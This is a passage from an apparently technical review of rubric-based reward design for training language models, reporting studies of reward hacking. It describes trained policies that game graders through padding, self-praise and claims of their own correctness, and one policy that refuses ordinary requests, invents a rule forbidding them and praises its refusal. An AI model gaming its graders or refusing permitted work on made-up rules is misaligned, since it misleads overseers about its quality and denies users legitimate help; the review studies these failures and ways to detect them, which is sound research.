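|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
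| Presence: mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Presence: list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Presence: specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence: factual correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence: forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was on the criterion for safety disclaimers, which a policy can meet by adding the same sentence to almost every answer. Specific statements carried half the weight but improved much less. The argument about fixed points for each criterion predicts this pattern, but specific statements are also harder to guess, which could also explain their smaller gain.

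The imbalance comes partly from how people and models write rubrics. A rubric writer can list what a good condolence note should contain, but not every way it might go wrong. Even a listed fault may have too little weight to matter. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that the total rubric score kept rising during chat training while the score on the conciseness criteria fell.

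### What is only a correlation

Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of criteria and train again, so they could not show that the balance caused the decline. Their evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more false ones (0.20). Absence-based criteria had no such link with length. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with presence-based criteria, so the responses seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Each setting also had only one training run.

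They saw the same pattern on HealthBench prompts, but overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The prompts themselves probably made the difference, since responses grew less. They note that HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria, but this can't explain the smaller fall because the policy had trained on the RubricHub rubrics and the graders who rated quality saw no rubric.

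Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the missing experiment in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on the plain checklist score, using the same medical data but a newer training grader. Average response length grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the trained policy's responses beat the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

In one example, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The policy answers, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then keeps starting over under new headings until it reaches the length limit, recommending the same antihistamines four times. Repetition itself doesn't change the score, but each new attempt may happen to meet another criterion.

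Ryu and colleagues then gave absence-based criteria more weight in the reward, but this raised the win rate only to 8.5%. Adding a measure of precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and correct, raised it to 68.0%, and the policy kept most of its gain in coverage. The low weight of the absence-based criteria was therefore not the main problem. Those criteria probably covered particular faults but not general padding, whereas the precision measure applies to every sentence.

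This is good evidence that a missing penalty for unnecessary or false material contributes to the damage. The win rates come from GPT-5.4 with the same grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, but the precision-trained policy also won 84.8% of the time under different instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to the weighted sum, because scoring the same criteria as one list reduced it. The two explanations are compatible, since a policy can offset a serious omission with easy additions only if those additions aren't penalized.

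### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, a grader's errors are mixed together and nobody knows the true quality of a response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known error. One grader scored each response against its rubric. Another looked for a single irrelevant feature and returned b = 1 if it was present and 0 if not. The policy's reward was

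reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Wang and colleagues tested four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature separately, once on an instruction-following dataset and once on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings on the instruction-following dataset and the format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced them by chance.

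The table shows when the exploitation began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful ones.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
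| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions, words | 1.09 | 116 |

Models sooner exploited the features that accompanied good work early on, probably because training reinforced both together. This ordering held almost perfectly, though across only six runs. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge, which suggests that a short trial run can miss a serious exploit.

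Here too, how easily the model could produce a feature affected how fast it spread. Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly, but the format spread slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, some models that exploited a planted bias scored as well as or better than models trained without one, so a general benchmark with a model grader may not reveal the problem.

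A bonus of 0.5 for one obvious feature is cruder than most natural biases, and the unmodified grader may have had its own biases. The experiment also covers only grader errors, not gaps in the rubric. But the researchers knew roughly when each exploit began, so they could test ways of detecting it. An AI agent that compared early and late responses, without access to the separate rubric score or the bonus, found all six exploits and dated them to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three.

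## Whether overall judgment limits criterion stuffing in training

A holistic score can discourage criterion stuffing only if the grader lowers it when the policy adds needless material and the reduction outweighs what the policy gains on the checklist.

### When adding material still pays

Suppose the policy adds a sentence to a condolence note that meets one more item. The item's share of the total weight is sᵢ, so the sentence adds (1 − λ)sᵢ to the final score. If it makes the note worse as a whole and lowers the holistic score by d, it also costs λd. Adding the sentence therefore pays unless

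λd > (1 − λ)sᵢ

which is the same as d > sᵢ(1 − λ)/λ.

With ten equal items, each item is worth 0.1 of the checklist score. At a λ of 0.2, the holistic score deters stuffing only if it falls by more than 0.4, or four points on a ten-point scale. Adding one stock sentence about keeping the family in the writer's thoughts would rarely lower a note's holistic score that much. At a λ of 0.5, a drop of more than 0.1, or one point, is enough.

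Each added stock sentence usually does more harm than the one before. Suppose a good note meets four of the ten items and has a holistic score of 0.90. The first stock sentence lowers that score by 0.015, the second by 0.045 and the third by 0.075, and each further reduction is 0.03 larger than the last. At a λ of 0.2, all six missing items are still worth adding, and the holistic score falls to 0.36. Raising λ to 0.5 limits the stuffing but doesn't prevent it. The fourth sentence would lower the holistic score by 0.105, which is too much to be worth adding, so the policy does best to stop after three, with a holistic score of about 0.77.

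If a sentence has only a one-in-ten chance of meeting an item, the loss needed to deter it is a tenth as large. At a λ of 0.5, that loss is 0.01. A grader giving whole-number ratings out of ten will often miss a difference that small.

The value of d can also be negative. If the grader rates longer notes higher, padding raises both parts of the score, and a larger λ makes the problem worse.

### The same criteria, combined in different ways

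The most direct evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which kept a set of medical criteria fixed and changed how the reward combined them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, three times with each reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded answers for coverage, the score on the criteria HealthBench provides for each conversation, and appropriateness, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria held out of training. One of the physicians' criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

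| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum plus one overall item | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Criteria grouped, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

All four alternatives to the plain sum improved both appropriateness and coverage. But none of them brought appropriateness close to its level before training, and the answers were still more than three times as long as they had been then.

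The holistic score here is implicit aggregation on a scale from 1 to 10. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, instead makes a broad judgment about each group of criteria. Before training, a model sorts the checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing. The grader gives one verdict per group, and the final score is a weighted sum of these verdicts.

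For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combined 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency has a quarter of the weight, and an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the group, whatever else the answer includes.

Grouping changes the incentive because a criterion earns nothing unless the response also meets the others in its group. If the criteria are independent, a group's share of the weight is S, and the policy meets each other criterion j in the group with probability pⱼ, then

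gain from raising pᵢ by 0.1 = 0.1 × S × (product of the other pⱼ)

Under grouping, the policy gains most from improving on a criterion when it already meets the rest of the group reliably. For example, suppose three equally weighted criteria together have 30% of the total weight. Under the plain sum, raising the probability of meeting one of them by 0.1 always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same improvement adds 0.024 if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.0003 if it meets each 10% of the time.

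The strict rule that every criterion must hold was not essential. Appropriateness was 36.3 when the grader could give each ProRubric group partial credit, and 36.9 when a single paragraph covered the whole checklist. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered it to 34.5. None of these versions adds up separate verdicts on single criteria. The single-paragraph version had lower coverage (33.5), probably because in about two thirds of its response groups every response received the same reward, which left the policy nothing to learn from.

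### What an overall judgment penalizes

The researchers also ran their test of edited answers on the other rewards. The table gives the changes in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Sum plus overall item | One holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −4.6 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
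| Paraphrase harmlessly | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With one holistic score, naming an item raised the score hardly more than a harmless paraphrase did, and adding a needless test clearly lowered it. But deleting the key advice still lowered it very little, so the overall judgment caught unsuitable additions better than it caught a serious omission.

The overall item in the second column is close to the universal requirement. It requires the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Its weight is equivalent to λ = 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of ProRubric groups for that prompt, so λ lies between 1/6 and 1/3. Naming an item still added 3.0 points, so the stuffing condition was not met on average. Training with the overall item recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because the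 overall item requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

The item was also imprecise. The training grader failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged about half of a sample of those failures unwarranted. The failure rate rose to 82% when the researchers added terms from the rubric to the answers, but only to 57% when they deleted the key sentence. Even so, adding the item to the list raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1 under the holistic score, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric.

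The holistic score recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, 37% when GPT-5.6 Luna did, and nearly all of it when the grader was Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training grader. A developer who checks a policy with a model from the training grader's family could therefore conclude that the problem has gone. No people compared the answers, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments on these criteria matched physicians' almost as closely as physicians' judgments matched one another.

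The result also held for a larger policy, Qwen3-8B. Its appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the weighted sum but only to 47.6 under the holistic score, a drop less than half as large.

### Length limits, drift penalties and new weights

The trained policies wrote much longer answers, but limiting length did little to make the weighted-sum policy's answers more appropriate. When the researchers halved its maximum length, its answers became 42% shorter, appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, and coverage fell to 30.4. A shorter answer can still leave out the decision that matters and fill the space with easy items.

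A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model (the KL penalty) raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, less than two points above the untrained model's. This penalty prevented the damage to appropriateness mainly by keeping the model from learning. Milder penalties reduced coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9.

Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting items, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights.

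### Where the holistic score helped less

The researchers repeated the experiment in other fields, measuring appropriateness with four general questions: whether a response puts the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the first training run with each reward.

| Field | Before training | Weighted sum | One holistic score | ProRubric |
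|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | 18.9 | – | 39.2 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| Science | 52.2 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.0 |
| Writing | 38.9 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 64.1 |

The holistic score recovered most of the loss in dialogue but little in science, where two further runs did even worse, at 42.8 and 41.5. The researchers suggest that a list of substantive requirements, such as deriving an energy from a physical law, overburdens a grader that must judge them all at once. If so, the difficulty comes from the individual requirements rather than their number, because science questions averaged only 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields.

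The science results also show that an overall judgment may favor the longer answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole science answers without a rubric, it almost always preferred the weighted-sum policy to the untrained model, but GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it had a clear preference. The trained policy's answers were more complete and more repetitive, and the two graders weighed those qualities differently. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the holistic grader, d could easily have been negative.

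In writing, training with the plain weighted sum improved responses by an average of 16 points over three runs, and both graders preferred the results. Naming a checklist item added almost nothing to the reward, which removes the easiest way to stuff a response. This can't fully explain the improvement, because naming items didn't help in science either, and unrequested material still raised the reward in both fields. The cause is unknown. Writing is still the most relevant field for a condolence note, and the result suggests that training on a checklist doesn't always produce form letters.

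### Adding only what the checklist misses

Xia and colleagues combined a checklist with a separate preference model, a network that is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer and that rates each whole response with a single number. They first sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. While a policy trained on the total score, its communication score stayed flat, and the parts of its communication and factual scores that did not overlap with other dimensions fell. Responses from this period listed irrelevant or redundant content to meet more criteria.

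Each prompt's rubric covered only two to five of these dimensions. A preference model can respond to the missing ones, but much of its score repeats what the checklist already measures. Xia and colleagues therefore used whitening to isolate the part of the preference score that doesn't overlap with the checklist. The steps for one checklist score and one preference score are as follows.

1. Standardize both scores within the group, giving z_C and z_H.
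2. Find their correlation ρ over the training data.
3. Subtract the part of the preference score that the checklist predicts, and rescale what remains:

residual = (z_H − ρz_C) / √(1 − ρ²)

4. Add the residual to the standardized checklist score.

In a group containing only the two condolence notes, A has a z_C of −1 and a z_H of +1, and B has the reverse. A plain sum gives both notes 0. If ρ is 0.6, A's residual is (1 + 0.6)/0.8, or 2, and B's is −2. Adding each residual to z_C gives +1 for A and −1 for B, so the warmer note scores higher. B's low preference score counts heavily against it because a high checklist score normally predicts a high preference score.

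The gain in this example comes from a change in weights. Expanding the formula gives a total of 0.25z_C + 1.25z_H, so the preference score has five sixths of the weight. With more dimensions, the total is still a weighted sum of the original standardized scores, because every step is linear. If ρ were above about 0.71, the checklist's weight would be negative.

The table gives the average Arena-Hard score over the last third of training. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which scored 61.8 before training.

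| Training reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Checklist score alone | 67.4 |
| Preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Plain sum of the two | 78.1 |
| Preference score as one more equally weighted dimension | 78.1 |
| The same, with whitening | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement over the checklist alone came from the preference score. Adding the checklist to the preference score contributed another 1.0 point with a plain sum and 2.5 points with whitening. Xia and colleagues did not test a plain sum that gave the preference score more weight, so a developer might get much of the same benefit by raising λ.

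Arena-Hard compares responses holistically, so it favors a reward that predicts such comparisons, just as HealthBench favors a reward made of criteria. Weng and colleagues also trained a policy on the same preference model alone, and it averaged 44.2, compared with 47.2 for training on their rubric. It was slightly ahead on WritingBench, but its IFEval score of 56.1 was below even the untrained policy's 57.1. The preference score's large lead on Arena-Hard doesn't extend to tests of explicit instructions.

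### Repairs without an overall judgment

*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria or their weights. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced checklist, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only at steps that keep that criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a check. On difficult medical prompts, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger grader's average score over steps 400 to 600.

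| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout ignored half of the criteria. Ignoring 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group scored 27.0% on the medical prompts, which was worse than no repair.

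Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If the condolence checklist contains both "expresses sympathy" and "acknowledges the loss", and each has an independent 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored on only 25% of steps. On the other 75%, a stock phrase still earns some credit. Dropping similar criteria together means both are ignored on 50% of steps, and this version further improved the scores given by the stronger grader in both fields and at all three model sizes.

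Dropout doesn't change the stuffing condition, however. Ignoring a fraction f of the criteria multiplies the average gain from every item by 1 − f, before the division by the standard deviation. Each item keeps its relative value, so a sentence that meets one more item still raises the score on average. Dropout also adds noise, mostly for responses whose advantage depends on a single heavy criterion. The stronger grader's score was also a checklist score, so these results don't show whether dropout reduces padding that no criterion penalizes.

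Xia and colleagues tried balancing the dimensions instead. They standardized each dimension's score within the group and averaged the results with equal weights, so that a dimension with twenty criteria counted no more than one with two. They compared this with dropout using the same policy, again averaging over the last third of training. (ResearchQA tests answers to scholarly questions against rubrics.)

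| Training reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist score | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Dropout, 30% | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing scored highest on all four tests, but its lead was very small on HealthBench, where the training rubrics were already fairly balanced. The final chat policy's responses were 13% shorter than those of the policy trained on the plain checklist score. Standardizing the dimension scores was essential. A plain average of the raw scores reached only 64.8 on Arena-Hard because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

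These repairs cost little because they reuse the item verdicts, but they can't add a quality that the rubric omits.

### How policies exploit overall judgments

A policy can also exploit a holistic score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained with a small model as the grader wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed details for no reason, and was excessively polite. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

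These habits partly reflect biases in the graders that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered one feature of a response at a time and compared preference models' choices with people's. The gap was largest for vague statements and jargon (over 50%), substantial for length and flattery, and smallest for structured formatting (about 15%). General language models used as graders differed from people most on length and vagueness. A policy could therefore raise the holistic score of a condolence note by padding it with vague consolation, even though readers would like the note less.

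The evidence on flattery is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human choices and found that people preferred somewhat more validating responses on average. But ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Training on human preferences doesn't uniformly teach a model to flatter, but the model may still exaggerate a small tendency if flattery is an easy way to raise its score.

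Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with one overall rating as the whole reward. The ratings came from graders of several sizes, which were trained to imitate the ratings of a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. When the graders answered without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the highest possible rating from their own grader while their ratings from the stronger model fell. Larger graders only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

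Giving the grader a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent the problem either, even though the rubrics made its ratings agree better with the stronger model's. Implicit aggregation works in the same way, so it may be vulnerable too.

Training with graders that reasoned before rating seemed to solve the problem, since the stronger model also rated the resulting policies highly. But when Liu and colleagues read one such policy's responses, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. The stronger model gave these responses high ratings even after they added instructions against this behavior.

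The same policy won about 90% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, where a different model graded the responses. High Arena-Hard scores, including those that Xia and colleagues report, are therefore weak evidence of good writing unless someone also reads the responses.

The two parts of a hybrid can check each other if they have different weaknesses. A refusal would meet none of the five condolence items, so even a modest checklist weight would keep that exploit from increasing the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies this idea during training. A model compares responses that the preference model scored higher and lower, looks for flaws that appear only in the higher-scored ones, and turns them into criteria that subtract from the reward. But a hybrid offers little protection against a trick that works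 on both parts. For example, a response that asserts its own correctness can lead a careless grader to mark criteria as met and raise the overall rating.

### When the holistic weight fades

Weng and colleagues lowered the weight of their global score, α, from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, so on prompts without code checks the stuffing condition becomes

d > sᵢ / α

The holistic loss needed to deter one addition therefore grows as α shrinks.

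| Training step | α | λ | Loss needed with ten equal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 720 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The holistic score lies between 0 and 1, so it can't fall by more than 1. From step 720 onward, even the largest drop can't outweigh the gain from an addition that is sure to meet an item. With these settings, the policy trains without this protection for only the last tenth of the run. If training continued past step 800, α would stay at zero and the protection would not return.

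Hacking often appears or worsens late in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger grader's scores peaked between steps 200 and 240 and then declined for hundreds of steps. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined 4,096 responses from step 600 of training with a rubric and flagged 3,082 of them for regrading because they contained claims about their own correctness. In 41% of the groups, all eight responses received full marks on the rubric. A holistic score would have determined the advantages in those groups, but its weight was zero.

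Appropriateness can also fall early in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted-sum policy's appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeated run, and ended at 23.8. Weng and colleagues' schedule gives the holistic score its greatest weight in that period, so it would be well timed for a policy that starts stuffing criteria immediately.

Reducing the weight of the overall rating late in training may also help. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment reached their most effective exploit of that rating after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, and a fading weight reduces the reward for such an exploit. The policies that Weng and colleagues trained did not visibly collapse. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 14.7 to 22.0 on Arena-Hard and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing test, but these gains don't show whether the schedule helped or hurt.

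A developer could compromise by setting a minimum for α. With ten equal items, a minimum of 0.5 would still deter any addition that is sure to satisfy one item but lowers the holistic score by more than 0.2. Occasional ratings from a stronger grader, or from people, would show whether the policy had begun to exploit the remaining holistic score.
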